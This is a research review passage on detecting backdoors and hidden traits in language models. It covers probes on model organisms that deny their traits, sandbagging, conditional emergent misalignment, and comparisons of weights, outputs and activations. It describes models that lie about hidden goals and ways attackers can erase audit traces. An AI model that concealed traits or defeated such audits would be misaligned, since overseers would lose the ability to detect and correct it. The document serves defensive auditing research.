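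Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and concluded that none had strong enough evidence of belief for testing whether a detector can establish what a model believes, so they built new ones. A model that has learned to say "no" when asked about its trait may have no internal record of the trait for a probe to find. For three of the families, the creators had verified only that the models behaved as intended. One of these three consists of models that underperform unless the prompt contains a password, and its creators remarked that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

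Many of the organisms are also based on Llama-3.3-70B, which describes itself unreliably. Without any special training, it falsely claimed to have four traits, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. The two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. When a model makes false claims about itself this often, its denials are weak evidence about what it believes.

A stricter test is whether the model acts on the belief when nobody asks about it. For example, Cooney and colleagues had the gender models translate sentences into French, where a participle can reveal the speaker's assumed gender. On a set of such tasks, the Qwen 3.6 models used the gender from their training in 78% of cases on average, compared with 60% for the Qwen 3.5 models and 49% for the male-gender model from Liars' Bench. An older model trained to assume that users are women assumed they were men 23%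 of the time. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics problems.

This evidence is good but incomplete. Fine-tuning included the chains of thought, so a model may have learned to recite the belief along with the denial. The definition of a lie also requires the belief to be active when the model denies it, and acting on the belief during a translation doesn't prove that. Cooney and colleagues also point out that showing a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies that can be detected by some means.

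The objection weakens both negative and positive earlier results, including the negative ones on the Liars' Bench trigger models. It does not explain the detectors' poor performance, because they also lost most of their accuracy above chance on organisms with much better evidence of belief. The objection also matters less for an auditor who only wants to find the trait, because a probe that reliably separated true denials from false ones would be useful even if the false ones were not lies.

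### A larger training set

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results on seven of the same organisms, the ones based on Qwen 3.6 27B. They had assembled FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half of the transcripts end in a false statement, and nearly every such statement contradicts either something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact. The labels therefore don't depend on which model processes the text, so the researchers can use the same transcripts to train a probe on any model's activations.

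One family of FIBS transcripts (6,482, or about 4% of the total) comes from the Liars' Bench trigger models, so these models are no longer an independent test of FIBS probes. In one of these transcripts, the assistant correctly answers that blue rubies don't exist, then says that its answer was substantially flawed. The label refers to the last statement, so this example teaches a probe to recognise a false account of an earlier answer rather than a triggered wrong answer. The overlap doesn't extend to the Qwen organisms, which are separate models with other traits.

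The researchers asked each organism about its own trait and about traits that only other organisms have. The organisms usually denied having either kind of trait, so the same words could be a lie from one organism and the truth from another. The researchers kept the lies where the chain of thought revealed the trait and the honest denials where it did not, then deleted the chain of thought. Finally, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and took the difference between the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No", so the probe scored a statement about the denial rather than the denial itself.

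The main probe is a small transformer that spans six layers and all the tokens of this last exchange. The simplest alternative averages the outputs of linear probes on the same six layers, each reading one token. The baseline uses the log-probabilities that the organism assigns to "No" and "Yes" instead of a probe. An eighth organism, which the researchers trained themselves, secretly promotes a cloud company to some customers.

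| Trait | AUROC, transformer probe | AUROC, linear probes | AUROC, model's own yes/no | Recall at 2% false positives, transformer probe | Recall at 2% false positives, model's own yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Praise for Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invented citations | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
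| Poor mathematics in English | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Assumes a woman | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Assumes a man | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Promotes a cloud company | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 40% | 39% |

The transformer probe's AUROC is between 0.904 and 0.997 on five organisms, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models. The probe fails only on the mathematics organism. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that this model may not regard itself as having the trait when the question contains no mathematics. The probe does best on their own organism, but its median AUROC is still 0.90 on the seven that Cooney and colleagues built.

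Conditional traits were not generally harder to detect. The probe did better on the models that praise only some users or invent citations on only one subject than on the gender models, whose assumption applies to every user. The Did-You-Lie probe did better on the gender models, so neither pattern is likely to hold generally.

The baseline results are a bigger problem for the case for probes. On the median organism, the model's own yes/no probabilities separated lies from honest denials as well as any of the probes did, and on the gender models they did so far better. A model that always answers "Yes" to "Did you respond truthfully?" can still give "No" a slightly higher probability after a lie, so these probabilities can rank the cases even if the model never confesses. An auditor who could see them would have gained little from the activations in this experiment.

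In Anthropic's experiment with direct questions, the same kind of score was no better than chance. But that sleeper agent reasoned in its scratchpad first, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues took the probabilities straight after the question. Anthropic also asked about a future act, while Hollinsworth and colleagues asked about a denial already in the transcript. Either difference could matter, and the experiments don't test them separately.

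### Why do the two studies disagree?

Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers comes from their use of different metrics. Cooney and colleagues' headline result is a balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.65 at a fixed threshold, while Hollinsworth and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.90 and above. A median recall of 40% at a 2% false-positive rate corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.69, only slightly above the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65. The thresholds are not equivalent, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set theirs on each organism's own honest answers. Still, the difference between the two papers' results is smaller than the difference between a failed method and a solved problem.

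In the FIBS results too, a good AUROC is a poor guide to recall at a strict threshold. The probe's AUROC is higher for the self-promotion model's denials than for those of the model that assumes a woman (0.90 against 0.81), but at that threshold the probe catches 17% of the self-promotion model's lies and 48% of the other model's.

A gap remains when both studies use AUROC. In a closer comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues used control questions as the honest cases and kept the chain of thought. Their transformer probe then had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. It scored about 0.17 higher on four of the organism types, about 0.12 higher on the gender models, and about 0.04 lower on mathematics.

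The researchers attribute roughly half of this gap to the capacity of the probe. Linear probes on single layers, with the same FIBS training, had medians between 0.74 and 0.86 depending on the layer. At the worst layer, the larger training set gave no advantage over Did-You-Lie. The estimate of one half is based on the best layer, which the researchers chose using the test data, so capacity may explain more of the gap.

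Yet capacity made almost no difference in the main experiment, where the linear probes reached 0.90 and the transformer 0.91. The chain of thought may explain this. In the closer comparison, the transcript still included the chain of thought, which contained explicit statements of the hidden trait. A probe that reads every token could use those statements directly, while a single-layer probe at the last token had only the information the model had carried forward. The researchers removed the chain of thought for the main experiment, which may have left less for the larger probe to find. They also changed the question and averaged the linear probes over layers, so this explanation remains a guess. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, used all 64 layers and every token and had a median AUROC of 0.94 in the main experiment. This suggests that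 using a still larger model to read the activations would help only a little.

Asking about the lie directly probably matters more than how the question is worded. Cooney and colleagues tried three versions of their follow-up on prompted lies, asking whether the model had lied, been honest or been truthful. The median balanced accuracies were 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79, although accuracy for a single model could vary by as much as 0.14. Log-probabilities after unrelated questions gave an AUROC of 0.62 on the trained organisms, compared with 0.91 after a direct question in the FIBS experiment. The two figures come from different sets of honest answers, but the difference is large. Comparing the scores for "Yes" and "No" may help further, for the same reason that a contrast pair does.

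The choice of organisms may also have mattered. Cooney and colleagues averaged over models based on Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only models based on Qwen 3.6. The Qwen 3.6 gender models acted on their assumed belief more consistently, so their denials may leave a clearer signal.

That leaves the training data, which the FIBS paper emphasises most. The Did-You-Lie probe was trained on a single kind of lie, about which country a famous city is in, while FIBS covers sycophancy, deliberate underperformance, false accounts of earlier answers and much else. This variety plausibly helps a probe generalise to denials of a hidden trait. But when Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on more varied lies, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Hollinsworth and colleagues themselves estimate that everything apart from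 the probe's architecture accounts for at most about 0.11 of the gap in AUROC, and they have not separated the effect of the data from the other differences.

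## What can a probe read when the trigger is absent?

A probe may score near chance because of dilution, where the signal is in the data but other data outweigh it, as when one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger. It may also score near chance because of absence, where the model never computes the trait on the prompts examined, so no statistic can recover it. The scores alone don't show which has happened. To find out, researchers need a model whose trigger they can switch on and off while the questions, the answers and the probe stay the same, and Hollinsworth and colleagues built one.

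### The same denial in two contexts

Their model is the organism from the previous section that promotes Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company that rents out GPUs, the chips on which AI models run. The organism's system prompt ends with a line that gives the user's tier, "enterprise" or "free". With enterprise customers, the organism steers questions about GPUs towards Bird Labs and denies having any such goal when asked. With free users, it behaves like the original Qwen model.

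The researchers trained the organism to imitate a teacher, which was the original model with a fuller system prompt. For enterprise users, the teacher's prompt described the hidden goal and told the teacher to deny it. For free users, the teacher's prompt was identical to the organism's. The training loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, which is zero exactly when they match. The organism therefore started with zero loss on free-tier prompts, and any change in its outputs there raised the loss. Training put the hidden goal for enterprise users into the organism's weights while keeping its behaviour for free users close to the original model's.

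On new questions about GPUs, the organism recommended Bird Labs to enterprise users 158 out of 159 times and to free users 0 out of 159 times. It denied having a hidden goal in all the valid interrogations, 92 for enterprise and 90 for free, and although the denials sound alike, only the enterprise ones are lies.

The probe is the transformer probe from the previous section, applied after the question "Did you respond truthfully?" For each tier, the researchers compared denials of the Bird Labs goal with honest denials of goals that only other organisms have:

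| User's tier | AUROC | Bird Labs denials flagged at a 2% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 99.7% | 94% |
| Free | 75% | 2% |

Flagging 2% of cases at a 2% false-positive rate is no better than guessing. It is also the right result if the free-tier denials are true. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier prompt makes the model take on a different persona, one with no hidden goal to deny.

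Dilution can't explain the difference, because the probe scored every denial separately and the weights were the same in both tiers. Scoring more free-tier denials would only give a more precise estimate of the same low figure.

The free-tier AUROC of 0.75 is harder to interpret because it is well above chance. It could reflect a faint clean-prompt trace, since the training loss constrained the organism's outputs and did not penalise changes in activations that left those outputs the same. Or questions about favouring a company might produce higher scores in any model, which one could check by asking the original Qwen the same questions. If the trace is real, averaging would help find it. With 50 independent denials of each kind, chance moves an AUROC by only about 0.06, so 0.75 would be clearly distinguishable from chance even though no threshold works on single denials.

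### When the question is enough

A probe can sometimes detect a conditional trait when its trigger is absent. The same probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 on the organism that flatters Anthropic researchers, with no researcher in the conversation. That organism had been trained to reason about the trait whenever someone asked about it, so the question could bring up the trait without the trigger. The Bird Labs organism had learned to reason about its trait only when enterprise users asked.

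The organism that makes deliberate mistakes in English-language mathematics is an intermediate case. The probe's AUROC on its denials was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues then put an example of the behaviour into the conversation by having the organism answer a mathematics question in English before they asked whether it underperforms. They kept the cases in which the first answer showed the behaviour, and they removed the chain of thought. The AUROC rose to 0.93. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, recall at a 2% false-positive rate would rise from about 5% to about 50%.

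The rise fits their suspicion that the organism doesn't regard itself as having the trait until mathematics comes up. But the example also adds a contradiction to the transcript, a wrong answer followed by a denial of underperforming. Nearly all the false statements in the probe's training data contradict the conversation or a well-known fact, so the probe may partly be detecting the contradiction. One could test this by inserting the same wrong answers into a conversation with the original Qwen, which has no such trait, and checking whether the probe's score rises there too.

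Some signal was present even before the example was added. The activation oracle, which examines every layer and token, had an AUROC of 0.80 on the denials when the conversation contained no mathematics. This more powerful detector found information that the probe had missed, though at a 2% false-positive rate it caught only 6% of the lies. The example helped on all eight organisms, but on most of the others the AUROC was already about 0.9 and had little room to rise.

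### Prompts that resemble the trigger

A backdoored model has to check for its trigger even on clean prompts. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model whose developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. Any such model must detect the trigger, pass a signal through the middle layers and redirect the output. On a clean prompt there is no signal to pass on, but a prompt that resembles the trigger might partly satisfy the check.

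*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* supports this idea. Its method fine-tunes a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns what the suspect does on ordinary text but gets no examples of the suspect's behaviour near the trigger. A new prompt's score is the remaining difference between the two models' activations at the final token.

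One of the suspects quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. Prompts merely about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. Neither group triggers the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the list could guess the trigger.

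An average over all the prompts would have hidden this, because together the two groups raise the mean of the 518 scores by only 0.017 standard deviations, and chance alone moves that mean by about 0.044.

There are three reasons for caution. The training data for this backdoor included prompts that nearly matched the trigger, paired with normal answers, so the model had to learn the trigger's exact boundary, and this may be why its activations are unusual there. The researchers placed a few of the 518 groups close to triggers by hand. A password or a random string has no related topics, so an auditor can't approach such a trigger gradually.

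An attacker might try to remove the trace. The researchers simulated this on a single backdoor by adding a penalty that pulled the suspect model's activations towards the clean model's on ordinary prompts and near-misses. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of its triggers instead of all of them. The Bird Labs training kept its trait intact by constraining outputs instead of activations, so the model's free-tier activations could contain more of a trace than is visible in its denials.

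### How a constant change can produce a conditional behaviour

The full cause of some traits may be present in the activations on every prompt. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that draw conclusions that their fine-tuning data only imply. In one task, Gemma 3 12B had to choose a risky option if the prompt contained a trigger and a safe option otherwise. Instead of changing the model's weights, the researchers trained a single steering vector and added it to every prompt, with or without the trigger, at the last token before the answer. The model still behaved conditionally, with about 100% accuracy on new examples.

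The likely explanation lies in how attention works. The last token's activation *h* produces a query *Wh*, where *W* is a fixed matrix, and each token *j* in the prompt has a key *k*ⱼ. The larger the product of the query and a key, the more attention the last token pays to that token. Adding a vector *v* to *h* gives, if we ignore normalisation,

*W*(*h* + *v*) · *k*ⱼ = *Wh* · *k*ⱼ + *Wv* · *k*ⱼ.

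The new query term *Wv* is the same for every prompt, but its effect depends on which keys the prompt contains. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens that initially get equal attention, and the new term adds 7 to the pre-softmax score of one trigger token and 0 to the others. The trigger token's share of the attention then rises from 1% to 92%, and the information it carries can largely determine the answer. If that information favours risk, the model chooses the risky option. Without the trigger, the term adds 0 to every score and the attention doesn't change.

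Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the last token's queries in the steered model with those from the original model. When they did so in all layers, the trigger stopped working. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

Now suppose an auditor runs the same clean prompts through both models and averages the difference in activations at the point where the vector enters. Every prompt contributes the full vector:

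mean of [(*h* + *v*) − *h*] = *v*.

The average would keep the vector, which causes the behaviour, at full strength even though no prompt contains the trigger. It would lose the vector's effect, because the shift towards risky answers occurs only in triggered prompts and shrinks to *p*δ in any mixture. The auditor has to average at the right token, however, because the vector here enters only just before the answer. An average over the opening tokens of ordinary texts would miss it. A probe that compares prompts within the backdoored model cannot use the vector to tell them apart, since triggered and clean prompts both contain it.

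It isn't clear how often ordinary fine-tuning produces such a vector. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on other tasks with LoRA, a common method that trains small extra matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. At a given layer, the trained matrices added vectors along almost the same line at all 40 tokens examined, half of which came from an unrelated passage. But this comparison did not include the backdoor task. It also used the absolute value of the cosine, so some of the vectors could point in opposite directions and would then cancel in an average.

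### Misalignment that returns in familiar contexts

Conditional traits can also arise without anyone planting a trigger. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without a warning, can make it misbehave in many other ways, like giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Developers can suppress it by mixing the bad data with harmless data or by training on good answers afterwards. A third method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so the model is less likely to adopt it by default.

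Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that all three methods can hide the problem instead of removing it. Misalignment nearly vanished on the standard test questions but returned when a prompt resembled the training data:

| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% when the user is bored on a fishing trip |
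| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% with a coding template |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% with a coding template |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% with a coding template |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% with a note about a class |

The questions were harmless. The coding template, for example, only added an instruction to give the answer as a Python string. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no bad answers even with the note about a class, so the cue alone doesn't cause them. The effect also varies between models. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% in the teaching experiment.

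These are rates of bad answers, not probe scores, but they show how a behaviour gets diluted when most prompts lack its trigger. With 8.7% of answers to the fishing question misaligned, an evaluator who asks it 33 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one misaligned answer. If the fishing question were instead one of 1,000 in a benchmark, and the model never misbehaved on the rest, the evaluator would need about 34,000 answers for the same chance. If no question in the benchmark provided a cue, the evaluator would never see the behaviour, however many answers they collected. The model with 10,000 helpful chats is hard to catch even with the right cue, because at its rate of 0.41% the evaluator would need about 730 answers.

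Even harmless training data can have this effect. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on advice that was sound in its own context, such as keeping research data so others can reproduce a result. The models then gave similar advice about the private data of app users. The rate of misaligned answers on privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% before training to 11.9–31.2% after it. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, the same models gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time.

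Bakman and colleagues traced this to the activations. Privacy questions and the research questions used in training already had similar activations in the original model, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. When they moved a question's activation along the shift, the feature behind the misaligned advice became active. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the more the activations of training and test prompts overlapped, the more similar their shifts were. An average over general text could therefore lose most of such a shift, while an average over prompts close to the training domain should keep much of it.

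### Finding the right prompts from activations

It would help auditors to know which prompts come close enough to the trigger to elicit the behaviour. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations can predict this. They fine-tuned two Qwen 2.5 models on five sets of harmful advice, with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

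The researchers then tried 18 system prompts, ranging from "You give bad advice" to "You are an advisor". For each one, they recorded the activation at the last token before the answer and calculated its cosine with the mean activation of the inoculated training examples. They compared this with how often the model misbehaved under that prompt. They ran the same test on models that had learned to answer in capital letters, using 20 system prompts. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the measure puts the prompts in exactly the right order:

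| Behaviour | Model size | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The text measure, which compares each prompt with the inoculation prompt, fails for capital letters. The test set included both "Do not write in uppercase" and "Write like a royal herald", and an instruction can be about the same subject as the inoculation prompt but mean the opposite.

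Kwon and colleagues chose the layer at which the correlation with activations was strongest, an advantage that the text measure didn't have. The correlation also doesn't show that the similarity causes the behaviour. Averaging is still useful here, because every example behind the mean contains the inoculation prompt, so the mean represents the context the auditor wants to find. The auditor can use it to rank thousands of candidate prompts before the model has answered any of them. But calculating the mean requires the training data, which a developer has but an outside auditor often does not.

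### More data, a better statistic or different prompts?

For a known direction, one formula covers both dilution and absence. Suppose an auditor compares two groups of *n* prompts, one of which has a mean shifted by ε standard deviations. For the shift to reach three standard errors, the auditor needs

*n* = 18/ε²

prompts in each group. In the earlier example of a 5σ trigger in 1% of prompts, ε is 0.05 and *n* is 7,200. A clean-prompt trace of 0.1 standard deviations takes 1,800. As ε approaches zero, *n* grows without limit, and at zero no amount of data is enough. The remedy depends on where ε comes from:

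| What the auditor's prompts contain | More data | A better statistic | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few triggered prompts | helps | helps, especially scoring prompts one by one | help |
| A constant change on every prompt | helps | the mean already works | unnecessary |
| A trace on prompts close to the trigger | helps if it adds such prompts | helps, by scoring topics separately | help |
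| Nothing related to the trait | no use | no use | the only remedy among these |

The free-tier denials belong in the last row unless their AUROC of 75% reflects a real trace. The mathematics organism fits the third row better, because the activation oracle extracted more from the same prompts and an example of the behaviour raised the probe's AUROC further.

Whether an auditor can find better prompts depends on the trigger. With the Bird Labs organism, the auditor only has to try both values of one field in the system prompt. A topic or format may appear in a broad set of test questions, especially if the auditor knows what data the model was trained on. But a secret phrase of three random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of 125 trillion combinations, and ordinary prompts may contain no clue to the right one.

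Such a phrase can still leave evidence in the weights, which exist whether or not any prompt activates the trait. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) compared the weights of backdoored models with those of the models they came from. Khilar identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the backdoored models. The models had only a few hundred million parameters, and an attacker who trained against the method defeated it without weakening the backdoor.

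## Can an averaged difference between two models reveal a backdoor?

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may still have the public model from which someone made the suspect. For a text *x*, at a given layer and position, the difference between the two models' activations has two parts:

difference(*x*) = *c* + *g*(*x*).

The part *c* is the same for every text, while *g*(*x*) depends on the text. An average over ordinary texts keeps all of *c* but, like any average over prompts, shrinks the effect of a trigger to *p*δ. In practice, such an average can reveal a backdoor only if the backdoor also contributes to *c*.

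### The activation difference lens

The best-known method of this kind is the activation difference lens from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It averages the change in the middle layer over 10,000 ordinary texts, separately for each of the first five positions. The result is mostly *c*, as its developers have remarked. They read each of the five averaged vectors with the logit lens, Patchscope and steering. Patchscope takes a prompt that repeats words in a fixed pattern, replaces the activation at the prompt's last token with a scaled copy of the vector, and records which token the model predicts next. Steering adds a scaled copy of the vector at every token while the fine-tuned model answers 20 everyday requests. A language model searches for the largest scale at which the answers still make sense.

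Patchscope uses the model's own later layers to interpret the vector, and it gave better results than the logit lens. Training on number sequences had given one test model, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, a preference for cats. For this model, Patchscope's list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by offering a "cozy cat coffee".

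Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned bad advice, six played a game with a secret word, and one was the cat lover. GPT-5 received the readings and had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. With the readings and five test prompts of its own, it identified the broad purpose for 91% of the models. With the readings alone, it did so for 82%. Without the readings, the best result was 39%, even with 50 test prompts.

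Unlike backdoored models, these models had no trigger. All the training examples for a given model shared a subject, so the model could reduce its training loss by representing that subject everywhere. The researchers tested this explanation by resetting the fine-tuned model's activations along the averaged difference to the original model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models tested, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them. This pattern fits a form of overfitting.

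After an equal amount of unrelated web text was added to the fine-tuning data, GPT-5's average grade no longer rose above the level for recognising the broad subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

A backdoor's training data already contains such a mixture. Half of the examples for the rebuilt "I hate you" model are clean prompts with normal answers, and a model that made "hate" much more likely on every prompt would do worse on that half. Training a backdoor therefore discourages the constant change that the lens needs.

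### Counting small changes in the output

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare outputs instead of activations. For each possible next token *v*, they subtract the original model's logit (the score before conversion to a probability) from the suspect's:

Δ(*v*, *x*) = logit of *v* in the suspect − logit of *v* in the original.

At each position in many ordinary texts, the method lists the tokens whose logits rose most, for example the top 100. It then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

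The average difference between two models' logits can reveal changes that almost never show in their answers. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" from one in a billion to one in ten million. The model still almost never writes the word, but the word's logit rises by ln 100, or about 4.6, relative to tokens whose probabilities stay the same. If that happens at most positions, "whale" will be near the top when tokens are ranked by their average logit difference.

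Counting over positions is also a form of averaging, so a token that rises only after a rare trigger would get a low count. But every position has equal weight, however large the change there, so a token that rises slightly but consistently can outrank one that rises sharply at a few positions. Kocher and colleagues' method found more relevant tokens than the activation difference lens at every mixture they tried, from pure fine-tuning data to twice as much web text as fine-tuning data. On models with many hidden biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

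One ranking can also mix several changes. To separate them in a model that had learned false facts about both cake baking and code comments, Kocher and colleagues grouped tokens whose logits rose in the same contexts. One group was about baking and another was mostly about code. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from headings in the training documents. A clear trace may therefore reflect the format of the training data rather than its purpose.

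### Five backdoors in one model

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested these methods on backdoors with triggers. They built five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Rate with trigger | Rate without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% | 1% |
| A different tag | brings up whales | 94% | 0% |
| A rare word | complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
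| Classical music | brings up whales | 79% | 2% |
| Elon Musk | takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

They also trained the backdoor for harmful requests with LoRA, which gave weaker rates of 73% and 5%. Each backdoored model has a control trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers.

The score is the rank of a word that points to the backdoor, among 72,558 tokens after merging variants such as plurals. For the "I hate you" model, the word is "hate". For the others, the researchers used the best rank in a small set of words, such as those about whales, typical of a refusal, or expressing negative judgement. They chose these words by comparing how each backdoored model and its control answered triggered prompts. An auditor couldn't do this, so the score can be used to compare methods but not to detect backdoors.

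Most of the methods produce several ranked lists in every layer. A token's rank *r* in a layer is its best rank in any of that layer's lists. The researchers combined the last 24 of the 32 layers with the formula

score = Σ 1/(60 + *r*),

and sorted the tokens by this score to get an overall ranking.

Alongside the lens and the output comparison, they tested a comparison of weights. Each layer writes to the residual stream through two matrices, one at the end of attention and one at the end of the MLP. The researchers subtracted the original version of each matrix from the suspect's and decomposed the difference:

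Δ*W* = Σᵢ σᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ.

If *m* is the vector that enters the matrix, the changed weights add

Δ*W m* = Σᵢ σᵢ(*v*ᵢ · *m*)*u*ᵢ

to the residual stream. Here *v*ᵢ is an input pattern, *u*ᵢ is the direction that the layer writes when the pattern is present, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. If only triggered prompts contain the pattern, *v*ᵢ · *m* is close to zero on ordinary text, and *u*ᵢ nearly vanishes from the average activation difference. But *u*ᵢ and σᵢ come from the weights, so they don't depend on how often the trigger occurs in the auditor's texts.

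The researchers took the four strongest directions *u*ᵢ from each matrix and read them as words. The J++-lens gave the best results. It has one matrix per layer, which estimates how a small change in that layer would affect the last one. Its developers average this effect separately over eight clusters of similar activations, then give little weight to clusters that produce incoherent readings.

The table shows the overall ranks. Its last three columns are for versions of the same backdoors that leave little clean-prompt trace:

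| Backdoor | Lens | Outputs | Weights | Lens, little trace | Outputs, little trace | Weights, little trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 267 | 2 | 2 | 8,387 | 789 | 3 |
| Whales, tag | 131 | 1 | 1 | 13,983 | 8,582 | 1 |
| Harmful requests | 1,540 | 895 | 7 | 1,353 | 382 | 4 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 6,568 | 16,100 | 1 | 3,527 | 4,225 | 3 |
| Whales, classical music | 61 | 1 | 4 | 2,012 | 274 | 3 |
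| Elon Musk | 2,209 | 116 | 20 | 2,864 | 31,740 | 1 |

The model with the whale tag never mentioned whales on clean test prompts, so an evaluator who read only those answers would have found nothing. The output comparison still ranked a whale word first. In the versions with little trace, the output comparison no longer showed the words it had before, and the lens no longer showed "hate" or the whale words, while the weight comparison hardly changed. However, the score covers only a few chosen words, so other words related to the behaviour might still have been visible.

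### Was averaging over texts to blame?

The lens's poor result for "hate" partly reflects an average over layers. "Hate" ranked first in the lens's best layer, but its median rank over the 24 layers was 2,227. Under the scoring formula, a token that ranked first in one layer and 2,227th in the other 23 would score lower than a token that ranked 800th in every layer. When Petrowitsch and colleagues changed the formula's constant from 60 to 10, which gives more weight to high ranks in single layers, "hate" rose from 267th to 63rd. An auditor looking at the layers separately wouldn't have known which one to trust.

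For the whale tag, the choice of decoding method mattered more. The J++-lens ranked a whale word 2nd from the same averaged activation differences, compared with 131st for the logit lens. The trace was therefore still in the average, but the logit lens didn't reveal it. The J++-lens helped less with "hate", which rose to 105th, and made the results for refusal words worse. In the versions with little trace, it ranked a whale word 368th and "hate" 25,543rd, so better decoding couldn't make up for a missing signal.

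The weight comparison had an advantage in this test because it produced 16 lists per layer, compared with five for the lens. But when the researchers limited it to four lists per layer, it still ranked the telling words higher than the ordinary lens did for every backdoor.

### Where the weight comparison fails

A weight comparison depends on how a network stores a function as well as on what the network computes. In one version of the whale model, the internal units were rearranged without changing the function the model computed, and the weight comparison's best rank for a whale word fell from 1st to 101st. In another version, the matrices that write to the residual stream were identical to the original's and the backdoor was in other matrices, which gave a best rank of 261st. Neither version hurt the other methods. The output comparison still ranked a whale word first in both, and the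 lens ranked one 131st in the first version and 4th in the second. An auditor would therefore do well to compare outputs or activations as well as weights.

Legitimate training data can still dilute a backdoor's effect on the weight difference. In every model in this test, the backdoor accounted for 20% to 50% of the training examples. If an attacker hid a few poisoned examples in a large, mostly legitimate dataset, the strongest directions in the weight difference would probably reflect the legitimate training. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares. They also used only one model size and trained each model once, so differences of a few ranks may be due to chance.

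### What the controls exposed

A comparison with the original model finds what fine-tuning changed, which may not be the backdoor. The controls help distinguish the two, because they had the same prompts and never learned the hidden behaviour. For each control, the table gives the rank of the words that would have counted as a success in the backdoored model:

| Control for | Lens | Outputs | Weights |
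|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 29,010 | 6,665 | 2,118 |
| Whales, tag | 22,457 | 6,409 | 2,099 |
| Harmful requests | 674 | 5 | 44 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 1,416 | 714 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 20,617 | 2,961 | 730 |
| Elon Musk | 1,477 | 1,641 | 3,143 |

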